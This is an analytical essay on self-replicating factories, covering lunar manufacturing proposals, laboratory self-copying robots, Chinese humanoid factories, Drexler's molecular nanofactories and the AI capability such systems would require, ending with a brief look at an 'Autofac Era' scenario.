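Ordinary dirt contains about 5% iron, compared with 30% in a good mine, and most of its metal occurs as oxides. Removing the oxygen takes a lot of energy. Lackner and Wendt would do this with silicon, carbon and hydrogen, all of which the system recovers and uses again. For iron, the process has four steps:

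1. Silicon removes oxygen from hot iron oxide and leaves iron: 2FeO + Si → 2Fe + SiO₂
2. Carbon removes the oxygen from the silicon: SiO₂ + 2C → Si + 2CO
3. Hydrogen removes the oxygen from the carbon: 2CO + 2H₂ → 2C + 2H₂O
4. Solar electricity splits the water: 2H₂O → 2H₂ + O₂

Adding the four equations gives 2FeO → 2Fe + O₂. The silicon, carbon and hydrogen cancel out, so the system uses up only dirt and energy. Aluminium binds oxygen more strongly, so carbon has to remove the oxygen directly at a higher temperature. The hottest furnaces would reach about 2,300°C.

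Manufacturers have used versions of these reactions. Reynolds Metals built a pilot plant that made aluminium with carbon, and it worked but cost too much. Lackner and Wendt expect auxons to have energy to spare, which would make the cost less important. However, hydrogen leaks easily at such temperatures and could explode in air. Freitas and Merkle note that other designers prefer hydrofluoric acid, which works at lower temperatures and gives purer products. But the acid requires fluorine, and Lackner and Wendt wanted to avoid anything scarce. A tonne of lunar soil contains only about 174 grams of fluorine, so NASA's factory would have to recycle almost all of its acid.

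The colony is supposed to double every three to six months. Starting at the size of a football field and doubling every six months, it would take about 16 years to cover North America. Bass writes that it could do so in ten, but the 20 doublings in that time would cover only about 5,600 square kilometres. At one doubling every three months, covering the continent would take eight years.

Even a six-month doubling time is doubtful because of the energy required. The colony would have less than nine months to recover the energy used to build it, whereas Binder estimated 1.6 years for solar power at present costs. The auxons would need much better panels, and their furnaces would also have to heat dirt that is mostly not metal.

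If the system worked, a million square kilometres of auxons would generate 25 times as much electricity as the world did in the mid-1990s, or about ten times as much as it does now. Lackner and Wendt estimated that development would cost between $1 billion and $100 billion, a range wide enough to suggest that they had little idea what the work would involve.

Lackner and Wendt planned no central computer. Each robot would react to conditions around it, for example by slowing down when parts piled up, and people would watch by satellite and reprogram robots when necessary. Lackner wanted the robots to be so cheap that the colony could lose some without harm. This approach makes control simpler than in NASA's design, though a robot still has to assemble another robot correctly. The design also relies on common elements, but Lackner and Wendt didn't list the materials needed for the robots,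 furnaces and chip plant, so they didn't show that dirt could supply them all.

### Starting with a factory that can't copy itself

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) tries to reduce the weight of the seed. Its first set of machines weighs 7.7 tonnes and uses 64 kilowatts. The set contains five excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a solar-cell maker, eight 3D printers, three humanoid robots and a power station. These machines can't fully copy themselves. They make cruder machines from poor alloys, and each later generation makes a better one. The paper compares this to starting with the technology of the 1700s and working up to that of the 2000s in a few decades.

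The second generation is 2.5 times as heavy as the first for the same capacity, because its metal is weak and has to be thicker. The third generation makes 90% of its electronics on the Moon and imports the rest. The share made on the Moon rises to 95% in the fourth generation, 99% in the fifth and 100% in the sixth.

If a new generation begins every two years and the printers run at full speed, the plan requires 41 tonnes from Earth in total and leaves as much as 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 humanoid robots on the Moon. If the printers run at half speed, it requires 12 tonnes but leaves 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots. The slower plan delays the larger industry by about eight years.

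Making chips on the Moon is very important to this plan. Electronics are about 5% of the weight of the first set of equipment. At that share, 40,000 tonnes of equipment would contain 2,000 tonnes of electronics, nearly 50 times the weight of everything sent from Earth.

People on Earth would operate the robots at first. A signal takes about 2.5 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, which is too long for delicate work such as tightening a screw, so each operator would work in a simulation that responds at once, and the robot would imitate the operator's movements. By the sixth generation, the robots would work almost without supervision.

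This design starts out as the least ambitious of the three, but several of its numbers are optimistic. It assumes that a printer makes 0.5 kilograms of parts an hour, while commercial machines of the early 2010s made 0.10 to 0.15. At those speeds, a generation could take as long as ten years. Metzger and colleagues would solve this by printing moulds and casting most parts, which is sensible because factories already cast metal quickly.

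The refinery is harder to believe because it uses only 10 kilowatts to make about 3 kilograms of metal an hour. That is 3.2 megawatt-hours per tonne, about a fifth of the electricity that aluminium smelters need. Mirrors would provide additional heat, but the electricity figure still looks low if much of the metal is aluminium. The projected size of the industry also depends heavily on sunlight. If the machines can run for 40% of the time instead of 70%, the industry ends up less than a tenth as large.

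The growing share of electronics made on the Moon is also an input to the model. The model shows how fast the industry would grow if robots could build a chip plant in lunar dust, but not how they would build one. It also leaves out the cost of developing the machines and paying the operators, so "affordable" describes only the cost of launching the machines.

| | NASA study | Auxons | Metzger and colleagues |
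|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 100 tonnes | A colony the size of a football field | 7.7 tonnes, then 4 to 33 more |
| Inputs | Lunar soil and some parts from Earth | Desert dirt and air | Lunar soil and ice, with electronics from Earth at first |
| Copying time | 1 working year, or 2 calendar years | 3 to 6 months | 2 years per generation, with no exact copies |
| Closure | 90 to 95% recommended | Full closure claimed but not shown | Partial at first, 100% by the sixth generation |
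| Power | 1.7 MW from a solar canopy | Solar panels | 64 kW at first, then solar cells made on the Moon |
| Control | Automatic or remote | Simple robots without a central computer | Remote at first, then almost automatic |

Later lunar proposals have kept the same basic idea. *Lunar Based Self Replicating Solar Factory* (2017) proposes sending one small self-copying machine to make parts for solar power stations in space, along with an electric launcher to get them off the Moon. In *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016), Metzger expects a self-supporting space industry to take several decades, beginning with mining water on the Moon and asteroids, which could pay for some of the early work.

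These are plans, and earlier ones have fallen far behind schedule. Freitas and Merkle mention a Japanese proposal from the 1990s for robots to build a lunar station by 2024, with pilot plants making oxygen and food by 2016, but neither the plants nor the station exists.

### What laboratory machines have copied

The NASA team also proposed developing self-copying machines in three stages. In the first, a robot assembles another robot from finished modules, such as circuit boards and arm joints. In the second, it assembles those modules from small parts such as chips, motors, bearings and gears. In the third, the robots build the machines that make the parts. A factory that starts with dirt would also have to make the materials.

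The earliest self-copying machines were much simpler than robots. Sipper's *Go Forth* describes small plywood blocks that the geneticist Lionel Penrose and his son Roger built in the 1950s. Shaking a tray of separate blocks didn't join them, but if the tray already contained a hooked pair, shaking made loose blocks hook into matching pairs. The Penroses supplied the finished blocks and the motion, so the machine copied only the arrangement of the blocks.

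In 2005 Hod Lipson's group at Cornell University built a robot that could assemble a copy of itself from modules. The robot was a stack of four cubes, each 10 centimetres wide. Each cube was cut diagonally so that one half could swivel against the other, and electromagnets held neighbouring cubes together. The stack bent over, picked up cubes from fixed places on a table and put them down to form a second stack. As the new stack grew, it moved to help build itself. Copying took about two and a half minutes.

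People supplied the cubes, with the motors, magnets and computer chips already inside, and supplied more as the robot used them up. The table provided the electricity. The copy could make another copy under the same conditions, so this was self-replication, but only at NASA's first stage.

Lipson's group argued that self-replication is a matter of degree. protein.xyz's *First Self-Cloning Robot* reports that the group devised a measure based on how much information a machine copies. This helps explain why the Cornell robot was a modest achievement. It had to arrange four identical cubes, which takes very little information, but it couldn't make the cubes, which contained nearly all the complexity.

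RepRap printers, by contrast, make parts but can't assemble them. Adrian Bowyer started the project at the University of Bath in 2005 to develop a 3D printer that could print its own components, and in 2008 one of the printers made the plastic parts for another. A person still had to buy the motors, electronics, metal rods and heated nozzle, supply the plastic and put everything together. RepRap designs spread quickly because hobbyists were willing to do this work, but the number of new printers depended on how many people wanted to build one.

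A printer makes a much smaller share of itself by value than it may seem to when its plastic pieces are counted, because its motors and chips come from an industry that no printer can reproduce.

Researchers at MIT have worked on small robots that crawl over a lattice of blocks and add more blocks to it. Some blocks would contain wiring and motors, so the robots could assemble more robots as well as ordinary structures. People or conventional factories would make the blocks, so this scheme is also at the first stage.

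*Hierarchical Discrete Lattice Assembly* (2025) describes how this kind of construction works. Software divides a 3D design into small cells and groups them into larger blocks. A robot carries each block across the finished part of the lattice and lowers it into place. The blocks slide into alignment even if the robot misses by about half the width of a cell, then snap together. The robot itself needs little precision, and small mistakes don't add up as the structure grows. This partly addresses the worry that copies of copies would become less accurate, but only because another machine has already made accurate blocks.

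Robots of this type have built useful objects. In *Reconfigurable Structural Robotic Assembly* (2026), a mobile robot assembles a staircase from lattice modules joined by screw connectors. The same modules can later form a chair strong enough to sit on. A block 10 centimetres wide weighs about 82 grams, light enough for a small robot to carry. But neither project demonstrates a robot building another robot, which would also require joining motors, sensors and wiring.

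### Factories where robots help to make robots

Industrial robots have helped make other robots for more than 40 years. In 1980 the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc announced a factory near Lake Yamanaka that would produce about $70 million of robots and other equipment in its first year with 100 supervisory staff. It expected output to reach $300 million within five years with 200 people, less than a tenth of what an ordinary factory with the same output would need.

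Even if the factory met this target, it could not have grown on its own. Cutting the staff by nine-tenths lets the same workforce run ten times as many factories, but further growth depends on finding more people. The factory also made robots and machine controls rather than copies of its own buildings, furnaces and chip suppliers.

The Chinese company UBTECH has opened a factory in Liuzhou where humanoid robots help make other humanoids. Rzeczpospolita's *Roboty tworzą roboty. W Chinach ruszyła pierwsza taka fabryka na świecie* describes two models, the Cruzr Y1 and Cruzr S2, that unload components, stack them on pallets and carry them around the building. In final assembly, they work with automatic vehicles, robot arms and manipulators that people operate remotely. Each new robot then runs for more than four hours under load, and cameras check its outer parts for poor fits.

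The Liuzhou humanoids mostly move materials. Vesti.bg's *Ерата на машините* also reports that they work beside people. UBTECH's vice president, Pang Jianxin, attributes China's position in robotics to its mature local industry, whose suppliers mass-produce complicated gearboxes, motors and sensors. Those suppliers do the difficult manufacturing, and the robots can't replace them.

TechRadar's *UBTech reveals world-first robot factory that can build an android* reports that the factory makes one humanoid every ten minutes and 10,000 a year. At that speed, 10,000 robots take 1,667 hours, or about 208 eight-hour shifts. A plant that ran day and night could make more than 50,000 a year. A shortage of orders or parts might explain the difference, but the schedule looks more like that of a factory with human staff than one that runs unattended.

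Vesti.bg reports that UBTECH sold 16,123 humanoids in the first half of the year, when its total revenue was $178.8 million. Even if all of that revenue came from humanoids, they sold for an average of only about $11,100 each. Fox News' *Humanoid robots hit mass production in China* says UBTECH is still trying to get its costs below $20,000 per robot, so the sales count probably includes smaller or simpler machines.

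Another Chinese factory, in Foshan, makes a humanoid every 30 minutes. It is a joint project of Leju Robotics, which designs the robots, and Dongfang Precision, which manufactures them. The line has 24 assembly stages and 77 inspection steps. A photograph in People's Daily Online's *Humanoid robots fuel growth of related industries* (2026) shows staff testing the finished robots. Car plants are faster still, but speed alone doesn't bring a factory any closer to copying itself.

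The robots would have to take over the harder jobs on the assembly line. In *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026), industry executives say the machines still struggle with tasks that call for intuition or depart from a programmed routine. Such problems are common in assembly, where a cable may catch on an edge or a screw may go in crooked. Until robots can handle them, a factory needs people nearby even if robots do most of the work.

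### From the best demonstration to the easiest design

The Autofac is the least demanding of the complete copying systems because it wouldn't have to process raw material. It would still have to cut most of its own metal parts and assemble them into another working machine shop. Metzger's first generation would be easier in that people would control its robots and it wouldn't have to copy itself, but it would have to refine metal from lunar soil, which none of these laboratory machines has attempted.

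Nobody has built a machine that both makes most of its own parts and assembles them. The Cornell robot assembled a copy of itself, but from four identical modules that people had made. An Autofac would need to assemble a robot and a full set of machine tools, which together probably have more than a thousand parts. RepRap printers make some of their own parts, but in soft plastic, and people do the assembly. The Liuzhou factory produces machines far more complicated than the Cornell robot or a RepRap printer, with help from human workers and a large network of suppliers.

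A useful next demonstration could be much smaller than an Autofac. For example, a robot could use a small lathe to make metal parts for a second lathe, assemble it from those and some bought parts, and then use the second lathe to make a third. Making the third would test whether the second could do the same work as the first. Machinists can already do all of this by hand, so the machine tools aren't the main obstacle. A reader of *It’s time for a self-reproducing machine* similarly called the AI that runs the Autofac the key part and the reason nobody had built one before.

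## Molecular manufacturing as a second route

A factory built from molecules might avoid some of the problems that make a metal one hard to copy. All carbon-12 atoms are identical, so the factory's smallest parts can't come out slightly too large, and carbon might replace many alloys. The engineer K. Eric Drexler has argued for such factories since the 1980s.

In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, a later edition of his 1986 book, Drexler (2023) starts with the protein machines in living cells. They are lumpy because each has relatively few atoms, and flexible because many of their bonds can bend or rotate, but they do useful work. Chemists usually mix molecules and let them collide at random, but Drexler wanted machines to carry reactive molecules to chosen places, so that the molecules would bond only where a design required.

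His first machine for this was the assembler. As Freitas and Merkle describe it, an assembler made of a million atoms could have up to ten thousand moving parts. Conveyor belts inside would carry components between smaller machines, and arms on the outside would build copies of the whole device.

Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) described a desktop factory instead. Its small machines stay in fixed places and do specialised jobs. None can copy itself, but together they can make every part of another factory. This is simpler than giving each assembler its own controls and full set of tools, and a machine bolted into a factory can't get loose. Small organic molecules enter in solution and pass through ten stages of progressively larger machinery. According to Freitas and Merkle, the factory weighs about a kilogram and makes a kilogram of products an hour, so it could copy itself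 in about an hour if it could make all its own components. *Radical Abundance* (2013) calls the same idea atomically precise manufacturing and says more about its social effects.

### Why small machines work faster

Parts can move at about the same speed whatever their size, so molecular machines would save time as the Autofac's small tools do, but far more of it. An arm of length L that moves at speed v completes about v/L operations a second. The weight of the arm and the weight of the parts it handles are both proportional to L³. Therefore

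material handled per second, per kilogram of machine ∝ v/L

Suppose a one-metre arm places a part weighing a hundredth of its own weight every ten seconds, so that it handles its own weight in 1,000 seconds. A one-millimetre version places a part every hundredth of a second and handles its own weight in one second. A million of the small arms would match the large one's output and together weigh a thousandth as much.

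A whole factory doesn't gain this much, because larger machines still have to join the small parts together. Freitas and Merkle give an example in which a one-metre module takes 100 seconds to assemble a product from eight pieces. Half-metre modules take 50 seconds to make each piece, so four of them can keep the large one supplied. With ever smaller stages, the total delay is 100 + 50 + 25 + … seconds, which stays below 200 seconds.

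The last stage therefore limits how fast the whole factory can produce. In Drexler's *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing*, small machines handle about a million times as much material per kilogram as ordinary ones, but the complete factory is only about as productive as final assembly in a conventional plant. That would still be remarkable, because a nanofactory would start with raw chemicals, whereas a car plant assembles parts made by thousands of other firms.

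The scaling rule also assumes that parts shrink along with the machine, but atoms don't shrink. A machine that builds something its own size one atom at a time has to perform one operation for each atom in the product.

### A worked design

*Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (Phoenix, 2003) describes a factory whose fabricators are cubes 200 nanometres wide. Phoenix estimates that each fabricator takes three hours to make a block of about its own size, containing 1.4 billion atoms, which is about 130,000 atoms a second. Other machines join eight blocks into one twice as wide, and repeat this 19 times to make a diamond product weighing about 4 kg.

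The factory is about the size of a large chest freezer but mostly empty space, and it weighs only 9.4 kg. It could copy itself in three or four cycles, or 9 to 12 hours. Engineers would need 250 to 300 cycles to build the full factory from a single fabricator. Phoenix estimates that this would take about 40 days if every design works the first time.

Radiation would damage some of the fabricators, so each group of 8,192 has 4,930 spares. The factory needs 140 kilowatt-hours for every kilogram it makes, about nine times as much as an aluminium smelter uses. Running it continuously would take nearly 190 kilowatts, about as much as 150 American homes use on average.

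Power supply would limit growth long before copying speed did. If every factory copied itself every 12 hours, one would become 268 million in two weeks. If diamond parts could replace steel parts ten times as heavy, about 160 million factories could make enough to replace ten times the world's present steel output. They would use 30 terawatts, at least one and a half times the power the world uses now.

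Only about a tenth of the energy in Phoenix's estimate goes into the chemical reactions. The rest covers friction, computing and a safety margin, so better engineering might reduce it. The three-hour cycle is even less certain. Phoenix bases it on Ralph Merkle's estimate of 28 hours for a billion atoms, divided by ten because Merkle thought the machinery could run ten times as fast. The same calculation gives nearly four hours for 1.4 billion atoms. Phoenix calls three hours "plausible, though not defensible". His design also assumes somebody has already invented the fabricator.

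### The dispute over chemistry

Drexler and Richard Smalley famously argued about whether a fabricator is possible. Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, objected in 2001 that an assembler would need several "fingers" to control the atoms in a reaction. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, he argued, they would be too fat to fit into the space and would stick to the atoms they were holding.

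Drexler opened the exchange of letters in Baum (2003), *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, by replying that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold a reactive molecule, whose atoms already hold one another in place. Enzymes also work without fingers, as do ribosomes, the structures in cells that build proteins.

Smalley responded to the comparison with enzymes by arguing that they work in water and can't make a crystal of silicon, or steel, copper or aluminium. If Drexler's machines worked without water, he said, Drexler would have to explain a kind of chemistry that had eluded scientists for centuries.

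Drexler replied that nanofactories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together, and keeping the wrong molecules apart would prevent most unwanted reactions. Chemists already make diamond and semiconductors from hot gases, without water. Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, and that the list of reactions that worked reliably would be "very, very short".

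Drexler's arguments about fingers and water are stronger than Smalley's. Smalley's last point is harder to answer because answering it requires experiments, and Drexler offered calculations. But a short list of reactions might be enough for a limited factory. Phoenix thinks a few reliable reactions could build solid diamond, and his design uses it for nearly all the machinery. A factory that also made food or medicine would need a much longer list.

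Heat is another problem, since atoms at room temperature never stop moving. The typical displacement of a part is

x = √(kT/s)

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the absolute temperature and s the part's stiffness. At room temperature and a stiffness of 20 newtons per metre, x is 0.014 nanometres. Drexler puts the tolerance at about 0.15 nanometres, ten times as much, and concludes that heat could cause as few as one error in 10¹⁵ operations.

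At that rate, Phoenix's factory would make about one error in every 700,000 blocks. At one error in a million operations, each block would contain about 1,400 errors. Drexler's calculation is sound for a part of known stiffness, but it covers only errors caused by heat, not those caused by impure feedstock, worn tools or reactions that take an unexpected path.

In *A Matter of Size* (2006), a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed molecular manufacturing and neither endorsed it nor ruled it out. The committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency of such systems, and it favoured funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations. According to the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, the committee also thought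 that molecules could assemble themselves into simple materials and devices, but that errors became more likely as products grew more complex. Drexler co-founded the Foresight Institute, so it had an interest in reading the report favourably.

### What experimenters can do now

Experimenters can move single atoms, though very slowly. In 2003 a group at Osaka University used the tip of an atomic force microscope, which measures the shape of a surface, to remove one silicon atom from a crystal and put another in its place. They used mechanical force in a vacuum, without an enzyme or a liquid. Smalley's list of reliable reactions therefore has at least one entry, but replacing an atom in an existing crystal is much easier than building a machine.

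The most advanced devices made this way are quantum computers. In 2025 the Australian company Silicon Quantum Computing reported a processor with 11 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, based on phosphorus atoms in silicon. A microscope tip removes hydrogen atoms from chosen spots on a silicon surface, and phosphine gas reacts with the exposed silicon. The tip controls where the phosphorus can attach, but the reaction that puts it there is partly random. The company's backers, which include the Australian government and a large bank, are funding the development of quantum computers rather than molecular factories.

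CBN Nano Technologies in Canada is working more directly on mechanical assembly. Its researchers have fixed specially made molecules to a silicon surface and used them to pull hydrogen atoms off the microscope's tip, reversing the usual arrangement. This gives them better control of the tip's structure, which normally varies from one experiment to the next. A nanofactory would also have to add atoms, and do so billions of times.

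A microscope that placed one atom a second would take 44 years to build one of Phoenix's blocks. It would take about 32 million years to perform 10¹⁵ operations, so no experiment at that speed could test Drexler's error rate. Even at a million atoms a second, a single tip would need more than a billion years to make a gram of diamond. Molecular manufacturing therefore depends on making enormous numbers of tips that work at once.

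The next convincing result would be a tool tip that adds carbon atoms to a chosen site thousands of times, reloading after each addition, with a measured failure rate. Researchers could then build a three-dimensional part, detach it and fit it to another part so that one moves against the other, which would show that mechanical chemistry can make machinery. After that, they would have to use one tip to make another working tip, because a factory would need more tips than could be made any other way.

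### What it would make cheap

Freitas (2006), in *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory*, imagines a household machine that costs $4,400, weighs 10 kg and makes a kilogram of goods an hour. If it runs half the time for ten years, it makes about 44,000 kg, so its purchase price adds 10 cents to each kilogram. Freitas allows 70 cents for feedstock gas and 20 cents for taxes, licences and finance, which brings the total to $1 a kilogram. When he wrote, shoes cost about $100 a kilogram and laptops about $1,000, so he expects durable goods to become about 100 times cheaper. He expects food and other nondurables to become only five times cheaper, because their prices are lower to begin with.

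Freitas's total does not list the machine's electricity separately. At his price of 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, Phoenix's 140 kilowatt-hours would add $14 a kilogram. Shoes would still be nearly seven times cheaper, but bread and meat, at $3 to $5 a kilogram, would be cheaper to buy from a shop. The Foresight Institute's earlier *The Spiral of Capability* put the energy cost at about a dollar a kilogram. Nobody can tell which figure is closer until somebody builds a fabricator.

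Cheap solar panels could close much of the gap. An acre of the diamond panels Freitas sketches would weigh 2,900 kg and produce 4.4 million kilowatt-hours in ten years. Even if the panels cost $15 a kilogram to make, their electricity would cost about one cent a kilowatt-hour. Goods made with it would cost $2.40 a kilogram, and the next set of panels would be cheaper still. The estimate leaves out storage and transmission, but it suggests that expensive power would delay cheap goods rather than prevent them.

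Households would gain less than these prices suggest. In 2005 Americans spent 12.8% of their consumer budget on durable goods, 29% on nondurables and 58.2% on services. If durables became 100 times cheaper and nondurables five times cheaper, the same purchases would cost 64% as much. The average household would be about 1.6 times as rich, even though it could own far more things.

Housing is a large exception. Freitas estimates that houses already cost about $1 a kilogram to build, so a nanofactory would help mainly by making them lighter, and buyers might use the savings to bid up land prices. Waste heat is another limit. He estimates that about 10 kg of active nanomachinery per person would give off as much extra heat as the planet could absorb without ecological damage.

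Freitas also expects manufacturers to prevent household machines from making more of themselves. A company might charge $4,400 for a nanofactory that cost it $10 to make, and customers who could copy one would never need to buy another. He thinks governments would support the restriction for safety reasons. Only the owners of unrestricted machines could then multiply them exponentially, and those owners would set the terms on which everyone else had abundance.

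### Whether it could mature without advanced AI

Running a nanofactory would take less intelligence than running an Autofac. Phoenix avoids sensors wherever he can, and his fabricators follow fixed instructions. His design is also highly repetitive, so a complete description might take about 100 gigabytes. More complicated products would need automated design, but chip designers already use software that isn't AGI to lay out billions of transistors.

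Inventing the fabricator is much harder. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson accepts Drexler's physics but sees no reason to expect the technology soon or suddenly. He guessed in 2013 that researchers had come 10 to 30% of the way in 27 years and so had one to three centuries to go, though his percentages imply 63 to 243 years at the same pace. Ordinary growth of 3% a year would bring material abundance in about 78 years, so at Hanson's pace molecular manufacturing would probably arrive too late to contribute much.

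These percentages are guesses, and progress may not be steady. Drexler's preferred path begins with self-assembling molecules such as proteins, then uses them to build stiffer and more controllable machines. Specialised AI can already design new proteins, which makes the first steps easier than they were in 1986. Wen (2024), in *Differential Nanotechnology Development*, also expects AI to speed up the field, and cites GNoME, a DeepMind system that has predicted millions of new materials. GNoME predicts which crystals should be stable, but a fabricator needs tools that can put atoms where a design requires.

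Molecular manufacturing therefore does not logically require advanced AI, and better microscopes and chemistry could be enough. But it still lacks its most basic tool, while the factory route with ordinary machine tools starts from equipment that works today.

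## How much artificial intelligence the factories need and which route could come first

Machine tools can already cut metal for hours with nobody at the controls. At the machining company that one of Feynman's readers described, robotic cells cut, cleaned and measured parts, and runs of six hours or more without human help were common. In automated shops like this, people still do five kinds of work:

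- They set up each new job by clamping the metal in place and loading the right tools.
- They clear faults, such as tangled shavings or a part that has slipped.
- They replace worn tools and adjust the machine afterwards.
- They inspect doubtful parts and decide what went wrong.
- They repair the machines.

That company's operators spent at least 30 minutes a shift on the adjustments after tool changes. A machine running day and night would run for 1,095 eight-hour shifts a year, so these adjustments alone would take about 550 hours of a person's time. One full-time worker could make them for fewer than four machines.

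### Why human help has to shrink

That ratio is high enough for a business but far too low for a factory that copies itself. If a million people supervise the machines and each works 2,000 hours a year, they provide two billion hours of supervision, and every doubling of the number of machines halves the hours available for each machine. The table assumes that a machine makes ten copies a year, as an Autofac would.

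| Machines | Human help per machine per year | Human help per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2,000 hours | 200 hours |
| 10 million | 200 hours | 20 hours |
| 100 million | 20 hours | 2 hours |
| 1 billion | 2 hours | 12 minutes |
| 30 billion | 4 minutes | 24 seconds |

The bottom row shows the number of Autofacs that material abundance would require. Hiring ten times as many supervisors would allow only 3.3 more doublings, or about four months of growth at Feynman's pace.

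With a billion machines, each can receive only about 1/270 of the time that the company's operators spent on adjustments. If a machine performs 5,000 tasks a year and each request for help takes a person five minutes, it can request help 24 times a year, so it must finish 99.5% of its tasks without help. The 5,000 figure is a guess, since Feynman says only that an Autofac performs thousands of tasks in its life, but any plausible number would require a similar success rate.

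### Four ways to run the machines

Remote operators could probably run an Autofac with existing technology. One reader thought this had been possible for decades, though never at a competitive price. To cover every hour of the year, a machine needs 4.4 full-time operators, so a billion machines would need 4.4 billion people, more than the world's workforce. Remote control lets a company hire people where wages are low, but it doesn't reduce the hours of labor. It would be more useful for teaching AI systems. Feynman suggests that operators describe their thinking aloud as they guide the robot's arms. He expects this to produce the best training data, at a high price.

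A fixed program can run without an operator as long as nothing varies. A 3D printer follows a long list of movements with almost no feedback, and most factory machinery works similarly. Engineers can remove a lot of variation by using fixtures that hold every part in the same position. But shavings from cutting tangle differently each time, and a program that doesn't detect a jam will keep cutting.

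With broadcast control, one computer sends the same instruction to many simple machines, which carry it out together, so no machine needs its own computer. This would suit molecular factories, whose parts are identical. In a metal workshop, however, the machines would soon fall out of step. If each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong, only 37% of the machines will have made no mistake after a thousand steps. The central computer would then have to find the others and send each of them different instructions, which would remove most of the advantage.

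Feynman chose specialised AI. A vision-language model, trained on images and text, would use images from the Autofac's cameras to choose the next task. Ordinary software would do the things he thought such models did badly in 2024. A calculator would handle arithmetic, project-planning software would keep track of the tasks, and computer-aided manufacturing software would turn the drawing of a part into tool movements. The model would still have to clamp the metal, detect problems and change the plan. It could learn from thousands of books on metalworking, some a century old, and from thousands of hours of video in which machinists explain their work.

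The model runs in a data centre, so the machines can share its computing power. Each machine uses little while its tool is cutting normally and more when something breaks. Feynman isn't sure how to add people's answers to the model while it is in use.

One reader objected in 2024 that language models were much worse at working through a list of tasks than Feynman assumed. That objection is now much weaker for work on a computer. Binder writes that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. Robots' manual skill has improved more slowly. Todd writes in *How quickly could robots scale up?* that robots are barely as dexterous as a toddler, though he thinks their dexterity is improving rapidly.

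*Robots* (2026), a paper by the investor Activant Capital, traces recent progress. Google DeepMind's RT-2 model succeeded at 62% of handling tasks it had not practised, nearly double its predecessor's rate. In 2024 the company Physical Intelligence released a model that could fold laundry, assemble boxes and bag groceries. In February 2025 another company, Figure, released one that controlled a humanoid robot's arms and individual fingers.

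A success rate of 62% is far below 99.5%, but the two aren't directly comparable, because an Autofac would practise the same tasks millions of times. None of these results measures how many hours a robot can run a real machine shop between requests for help, which would be a better test.

### Whether such software would already be AGI

Software that could do all five remaining jobs might be close to AGI. To find out why parts keep cracking, a machinist may have to consider the steel, the oven, the tool and the drawing. A colony with its own mines, steel mills and windmills would also have problems that belong to many other trades. If one system could solve them all, its owners could probably train it to do office work too, so factories would not have brought abundance before AGI.

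One reply is that metalworking is much narrower than human work as a whole. A controller for machine shops doesn't have to negotiate a contract, treat a patient or do original research. The designs also stay the same, so the millionth Autofac should mostly run into problems that earlier ones have had. This argument is convincing for a machine shop that buys its steel and electronics. It becomes less convincing with each industry the colony adds, although a separate specialised system could run each one.

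Another reply is that people can keep a small share of the work. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that factories using ordinary methods would need 40,000 to 120,000 workers to make 10 million humanoid robots a year, or about 80 to 250 robots per worker. The plan for one existing American plant is 500 staff for 10,000 robots, or only 20 each. Both figures leave out the people who make the motors, gears and steel, so they show only that final assembly needs few people.

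A harder problem for the factory route is that its controller would probably come from the same research as AGI. Vision-language models use much the same methods as the systems that write code and prove theorems. A model reliable enough to run a workshop might therefore appear only shortly before one that can do most other jobs. The factory route needs a long gap between the two, because the factories need time to multiply.

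### Drexler's chains of simple machines

Factories could also reduce the intelligence they need by using simpler machines. In *Toward deep automation*, Drexler calls humanoid robots costly, clumsy and slow, and cites a robotic hand that cost €110,000 in 2022. He would instead split a job into single motions and give each one to a simple device. A product that takes 1,000 motions can then move down a line of 1,000 devices.

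Suppose a product takes a thousand motions to make. A thousand robots, each making whole products, would together finish an average of one product in the time a robot takes for one motion. Now suppose a production line uses a thousand devices, each making only one of the motions. If each device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and moves ten times as fast, the line would finish ten products in the same time, and so make 1,000 times as many products for the same money. Most of the machinery in mass production already works this way, using single-purpose devices rather than robots.

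Such lines are expensive to design, and each one makes only a narrow range of products. Drexler expects AI to design the devices, and computer-controlled machine tools and 3D printers to make their parts. He cites an early example, a Chinese maker of chess-playing robots that says AI helped its engineers cut the cost of an arm to $1,000. With the original arm, the robot would have sold for about $40,000. This is the company's own claim about a toy, but it concerns the engineering work that Drexler wants to automate.

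Assembling a new production line from unique parts would still take humanlike skill. Drexler considers this one of the least important jobs to automate because it is so rare, and he would use human labour where necessary. That makes sense for a factory that runs for 20 years, but in an economy that doubles every year, half of all production lines are less than a year old, so building new ones is a large part of the work. Once demand is high enough, Drexler would mass-produce the machines that build production lines. People could then do a smaller share of the assembly, but somebody would first have to design those machines.

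His account therefore gives a believable way to make goods much cheaper without robots that can do everything a person can. It still requires very capable AI, because the difficult thinking moves from the factory floor to the design of the machines, which is a large part of the cognitive work that AGI would do.

### The Autofac Era

The Autofac Era, an informal 2025 scenario named after Dick's factories, gives a more complete picture of abundance without AGI. In it, AI automates almost all mental work within about three years and almost all physical work one or two years later. One to three people can run a successful company. Output doubles every one to three years, and governments invest in private companies and pay everyone an income from the returns.

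People remain in charge in this scenario because only they want anything from the economy. The AI systems have no goals of their own, including staying switched on. The scenario gives 70% odds that researchers won't manage to build motivation into AI within five years. It projects that the era will last five to ten years and end when they succeed. Even if AGI doesn't destroy humanity, the scenario gives a 35% chance that some other AI disaster prevents this good outcome.

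The Autofac Era uses a narrower meaning of AGI, which includes having motives. In the usual economic sense, AI that automates almost all mental work at a competitive cost is AGI with or without motives. The scenario is therefore a version of the AI route in which the machines stay obedient, not a case of specialised factories arriving before general AI. Its forecast for when AI could do most office work is among the earliest available.

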